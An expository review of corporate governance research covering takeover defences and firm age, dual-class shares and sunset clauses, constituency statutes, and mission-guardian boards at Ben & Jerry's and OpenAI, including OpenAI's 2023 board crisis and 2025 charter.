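The link between takeover defences and company value turns negative about four or five years after the IPO. Departures from the sample could affect this result, because buyers acquired 45 percent of the original companies and another 26 percent left the stock market for other reasons. But the reversal also appears among the same 544 companies, so the loss of good companies from the sample does not fully explain it.

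Johnson and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in what defences do for a company as it ages. To measure the costs, they estimated how share prices responded to various uses of money, using a much larger set of companies from 1972 to 2018. An extra dollar of cash was worth about $1.03 to shareholders in the first five years after an IPO but only 75 cents after ten years, presumably because investors expected managers of older companies to waste some of it. Buying businesses in unrelated industries reduced value only at the older companies. The benefits of defences declined with age. Sales to large customers, sales of durable goods (whose buyers rely on the company to honour its warranties) and having a founder as chief executive added the most value at young companies. These measures explain only part of the reversal, since age still mattered after the researchers accounted for them.

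Reverse causation is unlikely because companies adopted most of these defences at the IPO, years before the fall in value. It is harder to rule out some other feature that made companies both well defended and overvalued at first. For example, 409 of the companies went public in 1999, near the top of the technology boom, although the study adjusts for year and industry. The study's instruments are of limited help. The ordinary regression estimates that the link with Q is 0.196 lower per provision after year four. One set of instruments puts the drop at 0.36, but the other puts it at 11.98, which is absurd when Q is typically two or three. The pattern is well established, but the evidence that ageing defences cause it is weaker.

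It would also explain some of the conflict in earlier research. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell studied mostly large, established companies and found a negative link, while the Massachusetts companies that gained from staggered boards were mostly young.

### Why companies keep defences that no longer help

This matters mainly because companies rarely drop their defences when they stop being useful. In any given year, a company with defences had a 98.7 percent chance of keeping all of them, and 93.3 percent of the companies never removed any. The average score rose slightly, to about three by the tenth year.

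Shareholders who want to remove a defence usually have to overcome the managers it protects, and each shareholder who takes on that work gets only a small part of the gain. Companies were somewhat more likely to remove defences when keeping them was costly, but pressure from an outside organiser had a larger effect. Johnson and colleagues calculate that being targeted by the Harvard Shareholder Rights Project raised the chance of removal about 4.5 times as much as a typical change in the defences' costs and benefits did.

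Johnson and colleagues found the reversal only at companies with at least two of the three provisions in Cremers, Masconale and Sepe's commitment index. Because these provisions are hard to repeal, business partners can rely on them, and the company still has them ten years later.

### Dual-class shares

Founders can protect themselves more completely with dual-class shares. The company sells shares with one vote each to the public and gives the founders shares with more votes, usually ten. At ten votes a share, a founder who holds just over 9 percent of the shares has a majority of the votes. Adams and Ferreira (2026) report in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* that the proportion of US companies going public with unequal votes rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. When SpaceX went public in June 2026, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, Elon Musk had about 42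 percent of the economic rights and more than 80 percent of the votes.

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) objects mainly to arrangements with no end date. A founder who was the best person to run a company at its IPO may not be the best twenty years later, and nobody can remove him. He may also have little reason to give up control. Suppose he owns 10 percent of the shares, and ending the arrangement would add $1 billion to the company's value. His shares would gain $100 million. If control is worth $300 million to him, he will refuse, even though he and the other shareholders together would be $700 million better off. If he owned half the shares, he would gain $500 million and agree. So as a founder sells shares, he has less reason to give up control.

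Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, offer a theory of why the arrangement might help at first. In their model, a founder decides at the start how hard to work on projects that are valuable only inside the company. With ordinary shares, shareholders will want to dismiss him once the work is done, before he starts diverting money to himself. He foresees this and works less. Dual-class shares remove that risk, so he works harder, but the fraction of cash he diverts grows with his time in office t:

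fraction diverted = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

Here φ is the most he will ever divert, and τ is how quickly he reaches that level. The next table uses invented numbers. The founder's extra work raises the company's cash flow by 25 percent, φ is 25 percent, τ is 0.1, and investors' required return is five percentage points above the company's growth rate. An otherwise identical company with ordinary shares scores 100 in every year.

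| Year | Fraction diverted | Payout to shareholders | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 125 | 104 |
| 5 | 10% | 113 | 100 |
| 10 | 16% | 105 | 98 |
| 20 | 22% | 98 | 95 |

The share price loses its advantage around year five, long before payouts do, because the price already reflects buyers' expectation that the founder will take more in later years.

Kim and colleagues then examined companies that switched between the two structures from 1971 to 2022. In the 186 cases where a company adopted dual-class shares, its Tobin's Q rose by 0.21 in the year of the change, relative to companies that kept ordinary shares. It stayed higher for about five years, but the advantage was essentially gone by the tenth. Citations to the companies' patents, which the researchers treat as a sign of the founder's effort, rose and stayed higher. The extra price investors paid for shares with more votes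 also increased as companies aged, which suggests that control became more valuable to whoever had it.

Companies that gave up dual-class shares fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument less well. In 224 such cases, Tobin's Q fell at first relative to that of companies that kept the structure, then returned to about its earlier level. Founders chose when to give up control, so a forced change might turn out differently. Still, these cases provide little evidence that ending founder control raises a company's value over the following decade.

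Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on dual-class shares and firm value inconclusive overall. They also describe theories in which unequal votes make a founder easier to replace. A buyer can gain control by purchasing a small block of high-vote shares, which leaves the buyer and founder less to negotiate, though the founder still has to agree to sell.

### Clauses that end founder control

Some charters contain a sunset clause, which turns the founders' shares into ordinary ones on a set date or after a particular event. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose converting the shares after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller vote for an extension. A founder would then need those shareholders' approval to keep control beyond that period, whereas without a sunset clause he keeps it until he agrees to give it up.

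Kim and colleagues warn that a founder who expects to lose control will put less into the company from the start. Companies without sunset clauses lost value when they gave up dual-class shares, while the value of companies with sunset clauses did not noticeably change. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders with sunset clauses had weaker incentives all along, so there was less to lose. Investors may instead have read the charter and already priced in the end of founder control. The model also assumes that the founder does all his work at the beginning. If his later work matters too, having to win a vote in year ten might make him work harder in year nine.

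The warning is a change of emphasis for Kim and Michaely. In an earlier version of the research (2019), they concluded that most existing sunset clauses were ineffective and that good ones would depend on the company's age or periodically let other shareholders end the dual-class structure. They also found that older dual-class companies became less efficient at innovation, while the 2026 version reports a lasting increase in patent citations after companies adopt the structure.

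*Riding off into the Sunset*, a comparison of recent US IPOs, gives sunset clauses more support. It found that dual-class companies with sunset clauses did better afterwards than dual-class companies without them or companies with ordinary shares. Clauses triggered by the founder's death, incapacity or departure did best. They have an advantage over a fixed date because they end the protection when the person who justified it has gone. But the study also found a drawback like the one Kim and colleagues predict, as executives took fewer risks and the quality of innovation fell.

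Sunset clauses may also come too late to affect who runs the company. Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, studied companies that went public with venture capital backing. The median chief executive stayed 5.6 years after the IPO at dual-class companies and 4.4 years at similar companies with ordinary shares, and the difference arose because buyers acquired more of the latter. An earlier draft reported that dual-class chief executives often left after poor share returns, and that most left well before any sunset clause took effect. This is good evidence that dual-class chief executives are not immune to pressure. It is less reassuring about control, because a founder who gives up the job can keep the votes and choose every later chief executive.

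An end date also makes planning harder for the carmaker as the date approaches. In the first year of a ten-year clause, the carmaker can count on the sensor company's founder for most of the life of a new model. By the ninth year, it has to guess how other shareholders will vote before it commits to another redesign.

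## Do protected boards protect anyone else?

Defenders of protected boards also argue that directors who do not fear removal can keep promises to workers, suppliers and towns even when shareholders would rather break them. If so, a takeover defence that lowers the share price may not be harmful overall, because these groups, usually called stakeholders, may gain more than shareholders lose.

### Takeovers as broken promises

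Shleifer and Summers (1988) argue in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* that companies depend on unwritten promises because no contract could cover everything a good worker or supplier does. Suppose a machinist can learn to run a machine that only her employer uses. Learning takes unpaid evenings worth $20,000 to her and will add $50,000 to the company's output. The company promises her $30,000 in extra pay over the following years.

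| What happens | Machinist | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trains and the company keeps its promise | +$10,000 | +$20,000 | +$30,000 |
| She trains and the company breaks its promise | −$20,000 | +$50,000 | +$30,000 |
| She does not train | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once she has trained, the company can keep the whole $50,000, because no other employer will pay for the skill. This is the hold-up problem that the carmaker faced with its sensor supplier. The broken promise moves $30,000 from the machinist to the shareholders and leaves the total unchanged. The loss comes later, when the next machinist hears about it and refuses to train. If q is the chance that the company will break its promise, her expected gain from training is:

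30,000 × (1 − q) − 20,000

So she trains only if q is below one third.

Shareholders therefore benefit from having managers who keep promises even when doing so costs money. Shleifer and Summers think shareholders choose such people and then entrench them. One example is a manager who spent 20 or 30 years rising through the company with colleagues' help. When the promises become expensive, these managers would still keep them, but a hostile bidder who made no promises can remove the managers. Part of the premium the bidder pays shareholders is then money that workers were expecting.

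A small pay cut can finance a large takeover premium. In Shleifer and Summers's example, a company has annual sales of $100, wages of $70, materials costs of $20 and profit of $10, and investors value it at $100. Overpaying workers by 5 percent cuts profit by $3.50 and the company's value by 35 percent. If managers instead put half of each year's profit into projects worth half their cost, the company's value falls by 25 percent. A bidder may therefore gain more from a modest pay cut than from ending serious waste.

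Shleifer and Summers's main example is Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA, in which he paid shareholders a premium of $300 million to $400 million. Pilots' pay fell by about 30 percent and machinists' by 15 percent, and lower-paid recruits replaced many flight attendants. Shleifer and Summers value these savings at $800 million. After subtracting $200 million for the shares and profit-sharing that workers received, they estimate that workers lost about one and a half times what shareholders gained.

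Shleifer and Summers admit that TWA does not fit their theory well. Its managers got on badly with the unions and seem to have resisted Icahn to save their own jobs. In a comment printed with the chapter, the economist Bengt Holmstrom asks why shareholders who can choose loyal managers could not also dismiss them once loyalty became expensive. He suggests that managers overpay workers because it makes their own lives easier and scattered shareholders rarely object. Shleifer and Summers see the pay cut as a broken promise, but Holmstrom's explanation implies that it ended an agency cost. The TWA figures cannot settle the disagreement because they do not show whether workers had earned the extra pay through earlier effort.

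People to whom the company made no promise, even an unwritten one, also lose. Youngstown Sheet and Tube, an Ohio steelmaker that changed hands in 1970 and again in 1979, laid off more than 6,000 people between 1977 and 1979. In 1981 the median price of a used home in the area fell by 23 percent. Shleifer and Summers calculate that local housing could have lost more than $1 billion in value, though other mills were also laying people off. No shareholder received that money, so the loss would not show up in a study of share prices.

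### The board as a neutral referee

In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, Blair and Stout (1999) argue for independent directors without assuming that managers are loyal. They consider projects where several groups invest time or money they cannot easily recover, and nobody can tell how much each group contributed. If the groups fix their shares in advance, each can slack off and still collect, but if they divide the proceeds afterwards, they will waste effort fighting over them.

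Blair and Stout's answer is for everyone to hand control to a board that none of them commands, an arrangement they call a "mediating hierarchy". The company itself owns the assets, and the directors decide who gets what. Other scholars wanted to make directors answer to workers as well as shareholders. Blair and Stout think neither group should control the board directly, because a group that did could take the others' share.

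The theory explains why the law gives shareholders so little power over directors, which had puzzled scholars who saw directors as the shareholders' agents. According to *Team Production Revisited* (2021), the theory still describes companies well, even though shareholders became much more powerful in the two decades after it appeared.

*The Normative Desirability of The Mediating Hierarch* (2015) criticises the theory for failing to give boards a satisfactory criterion for their decisions. A board told to balance the machinist's interests against the shareholders' has no way to work out whether she should get $25,000 or $35,000. Stout's *The Mythical Benefits of Shareholder Control* replies to Bebchuk's proposal to give shareholders more power to remove directors. Stout grants that board control makes agency costs worse, but thinks the benefits, including more investment by the whole team,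 can outweigh those costs. That depends on directors using their freedom to benefit the team rather than themselves.

### Laws that let directors consider everyone

US states ran something close to a test of this. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, during a wave of hostile takeovers, more than thirty states passed "constituency statutes", which allow directors to weigh the interests of workers, suppliers, customers and others when deciding whether to sell the company. Delaware, where about half of large public companies are incorporated, did not pass one.

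Business groups usually promoted the statutes, and unions often supported them in the hope of saving jobs. In Pennsylvania, the United Steelworkers and many of the state's biggest companies backed a takeover bill that strengthened the local statute. But the statutes gave workers no new power. Under nearly all of them, directors "may" consider other groups. Connecticut's used "shall" until 2010, but like the rest it included no guidance on how to weigh one group against another.

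Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined what directors did with this permission. They collected every deal they could identify from 2000 to 2019 in which a private equity firm bought a public company for at least $50 million in a state where a constituency statute applied automatically, which came to 110 deals in 17 states. Private equity firms buy companies to sell them at a profit after a few years, so their purchases often put jobs at risk. The researchers followed up ten of the deals and found layoffs, a headquarters move or both after six of them.

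For each deal, the researchers read the merger agreement and the document the company sent to shareholders before the vote. They recorded how the two sides bargained, what shareholders and company leaders received, and any term that limited what the buyer could do to other groups afterwards. The sellers bargained hard. The median negotiation lasted almost six months, and in 78 percent of deals the price or other terms improved during negotiations.

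| Group | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median premium of 25% over the earlier share price |
| Executives | A median of $13 million per team as shareholders, plus $8 million in other payments; a commitment to keep the chief executive in 27% of deals |
| Outside directors | A median of $8 million per board as shareholders, plus $1 million in other payments; seats on the new board in 16% of deals |
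| Employees | Limits on layoffs in 3% of deals; in 68%, a promise to maintain pay and benefits, typically for a year, for those the buyer chose to keep |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of deals, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
| Customers | One promise, to respect an existing privacy policy |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |

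The few protections in these deals were weak. Five deals limited layoffs in some way, according to the study's text (slightly more than the 3 percent in its table), but all five agreements barred employees from enforcing the limit. Across the sample, 94 percent of agreements denied employees and other outsiders any right to enforce terms written for their benefit. Payments to shareholders and executives, by contrast, were specific and enforceable.

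The 2013 sale of the food company Heinz included pledges about its Pittsburgh headquarters and local giving. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh. Its executives had received $179 million on top of what they made as shareholders.

### Why directors had little reason to ask

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020) had already argued that directors would behave this way. Executives receive much of their pay in shares, directors' careers depend on how the shares perform, and only shareholders can vote directors out. These incentives give neither group a reason to help workers except where doing so also helps shareholders.

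Suppose executives own 2 percent of a company that is being sold and could negotiate a job guarantee worth $50 million to its workers. The guarantee would reduce the sale price by $40 million. Workers and shareholders together would be $10 million better off, but the executives would lose $800,000 on their shares. After the sale, the executives may never see the workers again, so the workers have no way to repay them.

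Bebchuk and Tallarita call reliance on directors' discretion "inadequate and substantially counterproductive". They consider it counterproductive because it makes directors less accountable to shareholders and raises hopes that weaken the demand for laws to protect workers directly.

A common worry is that directors who answer to every group can't be held accountable by any of them. They can defend rejecting a bid as good for workers, or accepting one that closes a factory as good for shareholders. With no rule for weighing the two, it is hard to show that either decision was wrong. Sceptics therefore suspect that managers wanted the statutes mainly as another reason to refuse bids that threatened their own jobs.

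The worry that discretion frees directors from shareholders is in tension with the argument about incentives. If pay and votes tie directors closely to shareholders, letting directors consider workers should do shareholders little harm, and shareholders did well in these 110 deals. The evidence that discretion failed to help workers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it freed directors from shareholders.

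### Other explanations for the missing protections

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita tested several ways in which directors might have wanted to help but felt unable to:

- **Unclear law.** Four states' statutes expressly say that shareholders do not take priority. The 37 deals involving companies from those states in the sample had just as few protections.
- **Fear of Delaware's rule.** Under the *Revlon* decision, a Delaware board that has decided to sell must seek the best price for shareholders, and courts elsewhere might have copied this. But 58 deals took place in states whose courts had rejected *Revlon*, and 95 percent of them had no limits on layoffs.
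- **The shareholder vote.** In 30 deals, the premium exceeded 25 percent and holders of more than 70 percent of all shares voted in favour, so directors could probably have given up a little of the price. Only two of these deals had any protection. One buyer promised to keep 25 named employees, and another to leave the headquarters in place for a year if that was "commercially reasonable".
- **Old-fashioned attitudes.** The 16 deals from 2017 to 2019, when executives talked much more about stakeholders, looked like the rest.

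The test of attitudes is the least convincing. In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, published its promise to "deliver value" to all stakeholders, so the sample covers only the four months after it.

The study also lacks a comparison with deals in states without these statutes. The researchers reply that they do not need one, because a law cannot have produced protections that do not exist. This is right for the terms of the agreements, but it leaves out anything a board did outside them, such as choosing the bidder with the better record on layoffs. Boards had another offer to choose from in 44 percent of deals.

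### Sales that never happened, and companies that are not for sale

The sample includes only companies that agreed to a sale, so it would leave out those run by the loyal managers Shleifer and Summers describe, who would have refused. Bebchuk and colleagues answer that directors who cared about workers would sometimes have sold with worker protections attached, since that would leave everyone better off, so the sample should contain a fair number of such deals.

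This answer is only partly convincing. Shleifer and Summers describe promises that are unwritten because they are hard to put into a contract, so a director may be able to honour them only by refusing to sell. But some protections are easy to write, such as a year's severance pay or a right for employees to enforce the terms in the agreement. A desire to refuse bad deals does not explain why directors who did sell left those out.

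The sample is also narrow because it excludes sales to other operating companies. The researchers had collected a large set of those deals and report that leaders generally did not bargain for stakeholders in them either. They left them out because such buyers pose less risk to workers on average, which makes missing protections less informative.

The study observed directors during a sale, so it cannot show that they treat workers equally badly the rest of the time. A company that breaks its word to a worker this year will struggle to train anyone next year. Even selfish managers therefore have a reason to keep promises while they expect to stay, but a sale removes much of that reason.

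That supports the stakeholder theory less than it might seem to. A company that treats workers well because it needs them next year is also serving its shareholders, and its directors need no special protection to do so. Protection matters when keeping a promise would only cost shareholders money. A sale of the company is one of the few times outsiders can see what directors do in that situation, and legislators wrote these statutes with sales in mind.

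The statutes also gave directors permission but little independence. Shareholders could still vote the directors out and had to approve the sale, and most directors owned shares. A board whose members own no shares and cannot be removed by investors would be a better test of Blair and Stout's idea. Some companies have tried versions of such a board to protect a social mission.

### When the pressure comes from shareholders

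If directors don't protect outsiders, giving shareholders more control might not help outsiders either. *How Corporate Governance Shapes Social Costs* (Chen and Wittry, 2025) examines how trying to control managers can itself cause harm. Shareholders can watch a manager closely, or they can pay for results and watch less. When watching becomes more expensive, for example because many small shareholders have replaced a few large ones, companies rely more on performance pay. The manager then produces more, which increases pollution if production pollutes.

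Chen and Wittry tested this on the US coal industry. The full article, *Production and Externalities*, finds that more dispersed ownership leads to an 11 percent increase in production. They add that campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in harmful companies could backfire in the same way if the shareholders who sell are the ones who were monitoring those companies.

This supports Bebchuk and Tallarita's view that pay makes managers serve shareholders even when others suffer, but it does not straightforwardly justify protecting boards. In Chen and Wittry's account, harm grows when strong financial incentives replace close oversight. A staggered board also weakens oversight, and shareholders who cannot easily remove directors may insist on tying executives' pay more tightly to profit. Outsiders could then be worse off under a protected board than under one that large shareholders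 supervise closely.

For a while, many people hoped that large shareholders would look after outsiders themselves. Roe (2026), in *Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed*, traces this hope to the growth of investment firms such as BlackRock, which hold shares across the whole market. Suppose such a firm owns 5 percent of every listed company. If one power company saves $10 million by polluting and the pollution costs other listed companies $30 million, the investor gains $500,000 on the first and loses $1.5 million on the rest. It therefore has a financial reason to object, unlike an investor who owns only the power company. But that reason covers only harm to other companies in its portfolio, which would mostly exclude a fall in Youngstown house prices.

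Hundreds of companies rewrote their statements of purpose, hired sustainability officers and made public commitments, then reversed almost all of it within a few years, according to the ECGI podcast episode *The Limits of Private Sector-led Reform with Mark Roe*. Roe argues that the failure followed from the premise of private sector-led reform, not from bad luck. *Why shareholder-driven corporate social responsibility failed*, Altiorem's summary of his paper, attributes the failure to politics, since the forces that block government regulation also break up private attempts to replace it. The main example is BlackRock's conflict with Texas.

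If Roe is right, protecting directors from their shareholders would not have saved those commitments, because much of the pressure to drop them came from politicians.

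## Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI: mission boards that investors could not remove

Directors rarely bargain for anyone but shareholders when shareholders can vote them out. A company that wants to protect other people might therefore appoint directors whom shareholders cannot remove. Few companies with outside investors have done this. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) count three: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

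They call the people who hold this power "mission guardians". Guardians choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, guardians are agents without a principal, since nobody can fire them.

Most critics expect guardians to do too little and give way to profit. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can tie a manager's pay to profit, but it has no comparable measure of benefit to humanity, so guardians are neither rewarded for serving the mission well nor afraid of dismissal. Fried and Reiter call the worst outcome "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also set back the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. The term does not cover guardians who cost investors money while advancing the mission, since they would be doing their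 job.

Fried and Reiter think double trouble occurred at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the two companies whose investors had no agreed way to remove the guardians. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of investors can remove them.

### The agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it famous for progressive politics as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had fallen almost by half from their peak, and buyers were interested. The consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to share control with an eleven-member board and to choose only two of the members. The other nine were independent directors who elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

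| Unilever's powers | The board's powers |
|---|---|
| Appoint the chief executive | Oversee eleven social priorities, including sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows |
| Run finance and operations | Protect the "essential integrity" of the brand, and block licences or other uses of the name that a majority reasonably finds inconsistent with it |
| Decide everything the agreement does not give to the board | Direct the company's charitable giving |

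The agreement also barred Unilever from stopping the board from doing its job. But it left an awkward overlap, because a licence to make and sell the ice cream is both a business contract and a use of the Ben & Jerry's name.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The board approved flavours supporting Barack Obama and action on climate change. By the board's account, the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever backed down after the board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy. If that account is right, the directors did more for a local community than almost any of the boards in the 110 company sales that Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita studied.

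### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in the West Bank. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end the West Bank sales. In July 2020 the board, by then chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not easily stop selling in the settlements while still selling elsewhere.

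In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that it had not agreed to this.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, as did some Unilever shareholders. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined its board.

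The boycott harmed Unilever, but nobody has measured by how much. Fried and Reiter report that the company's market value fell by almost $10 billion very quickly. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure separates the effect of the boycott from that of other news. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, and the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall in the share price has a headline that attributes it to commodity costs. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive left, but the headline of the Reuters story they cite lists first a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed bid for a consumer health business. The states sold almost $1 billion of holdings in a company worth about $150 billion, or well under 1 percent.

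Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by giving him outright ownership of the business in Israel and the West Bank, along with rights to the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Before the boycott he needed a licence that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew, but now he can sell there indefinitely. Fried and Reiter cite this as evidence that the directors defeated their own purpose.

### The directors' side of the dispute

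The directors believed Unilever had broken the agreement, because they had the main responsibility for protecting the brand and Unilever had handed part of it to someone else without their consent. They sued in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million each to human rights groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In 2023 it also agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The directors lost the dispute over the licence, but Unilever's promises came to at least $25 million, most of it for people the directors had meant to help.

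The directors had more trouble collecting the money. In November 2024 they sued again, alleging that Unilever had missed payments and censored statements about Gaza. They later added that Unilever had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and removed a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said that the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. An arbitrator had already sided with Unilever on one point, finding in March 2024 that it acted reasonably in rejecting Mittal's first choice of recipients.

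The two sides also disagree about what the mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside it. The agreement tied new objectives to the company's historical ones, the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan", and in 2000 Ben & Jerry's had promised to help Unilever obtain the right to do business in Israel. The board relied on its duty to protect the brand, which is vague enough to cover many kinds of action. Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* that, for Cohen, the issue is whether the company will keep taking "stands that not everybody agrees with".

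If Fried and Reiter are right about the mission, we can learn little from the boycott's failure about how well guardians protect the mission Unilever agreed to. Their argument still holds because they judge the directors by the directors' own view of the mission. But it leaves out the eleven written priorities, and a fair assessment of the arrangement would have to consider how those fared over 25 years.

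### How a new owner removed the board

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors refused and were off the board by 1 January 2026. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry's board* reported that the board, which had recently had eight members, was left with two, both from the owner's side.

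The former directors challenged the changes in court, but in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of their lawsuit (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The judge held that the merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still contest the new eligibility rules, and their claims over missed payments continue.

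Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation. The new directors have backgrounds in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, 2026). Cohen told Wells-Spackman that the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said that the appointments complied with the merger agreement. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and Magnum accuses her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026).

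So the owner may always have been able to remove these directors. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the move is in dispute and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, behaved as if the directors were secure, which is enough for their argument about harm to investors. But the episode exposes two weak points for anyone designing such a board. The owner could rewrite the rules on who may serve, and the directors had only a limited right to sue. Employees in the company sales that Bebchuk and colleagues studied could rarely sue either.

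Before Magnum changed the bylaws, van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, judged the board "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective at protecting the mission than the contractual promises around it. The comparison may still hold, since the board lasted 25 years, but removing it took only weeks once an owner was willing to try.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for this. In 2019 they moved the work into a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, and capped those investors' returns. The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary and still chose their own successors. OpenAI told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the mission came before profit.

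Microsoft eventually committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the subsidiary. It had no vote on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft found out a few minutes before the public did. Over the weekend, investors and senior managers pressed for his return. When OpenAI's strategy chief told the directors they could not have a duty to let the company die, one of them answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. On Sunday the board appointed a second interim chief executive, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues.

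By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had taken part in the dismissal. On Wednesday the board gave in. Altman came back, and every director except Adam D'Angelo left.

Fried and Reiter see OpenAI as another case of double trouble. The directors nearly wiped out the investors and left OpenAI with the same chief executive and without most of the people who had tried to restrain him. News reports describe Sutskever and Mira Murati, the technology chief, as among the more safety-minded people at OpenAI. Both later left and started competing companies.

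Investors faced the risk of a loss more than an actual loss. By June 2026, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The link to the later departures is weak, because both Sutskever and Murati had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

### The opposite worry: guardians who give in

The same five days are central to the argument that guardians do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, treats Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have moved far from its original commitments. "Amoral drift" is a gradual slide from a public purpose towards profit, and the chapter suggests it may be inevitable.

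Employees are central to this argument. An AI developer pays its researchers partly in shares and cannot easily replace them. If the board takes a step that could make the shares worthless, a researcher who holds $2 million of them could lose that money, while a director with no shares would lose nothing. The researcher therefore has a strong reason to resist, and she can quickly get a job at a rival. The chapter calls such employees "superstakeholders". OpenAI's directors could legally have overruled them, but the company would have been left with almost no staff.

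Investors also have influence because AI companies need their money. Roberto Tallarita, who co-wrote the earlier work on stakeholder governance, argued in a 2023 article that AI development needs so much capital that even creative structures will "struggle to tame the profit motive". Fried and Reiter quote that article and also cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who points out that venture investors pay in stages. An investor who has yet to provide the next billion dollars can ask the company to put safety second, even without a board seat.

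These arguments conflict less than they appear to. On Friday OpenAI's board took a step its investors could not accept, and by Wednesday it had yielded to them. At both companies, the directors had the legal power to start a fight but lacked the practical power to win it. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse a licence, but Unilever ran the business and could give it away. OpenAI's directors legally controlled the company, but its value depended on employees who could leave.

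Competition limits what even successful guardians can achieve. Fried and Reiter expect that if one developer shelves a profitable but dangerous project, companies without guardians will take it up.

### OpenAI's 2025 charter

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take control away from its nonprofit. SoftBank, an investor, had made new funding conditional on replacing the capped-profit company. The proposal looked like mission drift, but OpenAI changed it after resistance from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit. The structure that took effect on 28 October 2025 removed the cap on profits but kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control.

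The for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit, the interests of people it affects and a stated public benefit. The Foundation owns 26 percent of it and controls it in several ways:

- **Directors.** The Foundation appoints all of them and can remove them. Holders of two thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the board in any year, but the Foundation can immediately appoint replacements of its choice.
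- **Vetoes.** The Foundation can block changes to the company's stated public benefit and certain major transactions.
- **Releases.** The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

The charter also contains an unusual rule that directors "must solely consider the Mission" when deciding safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests in these decisions, and they face no liability for following the rule.

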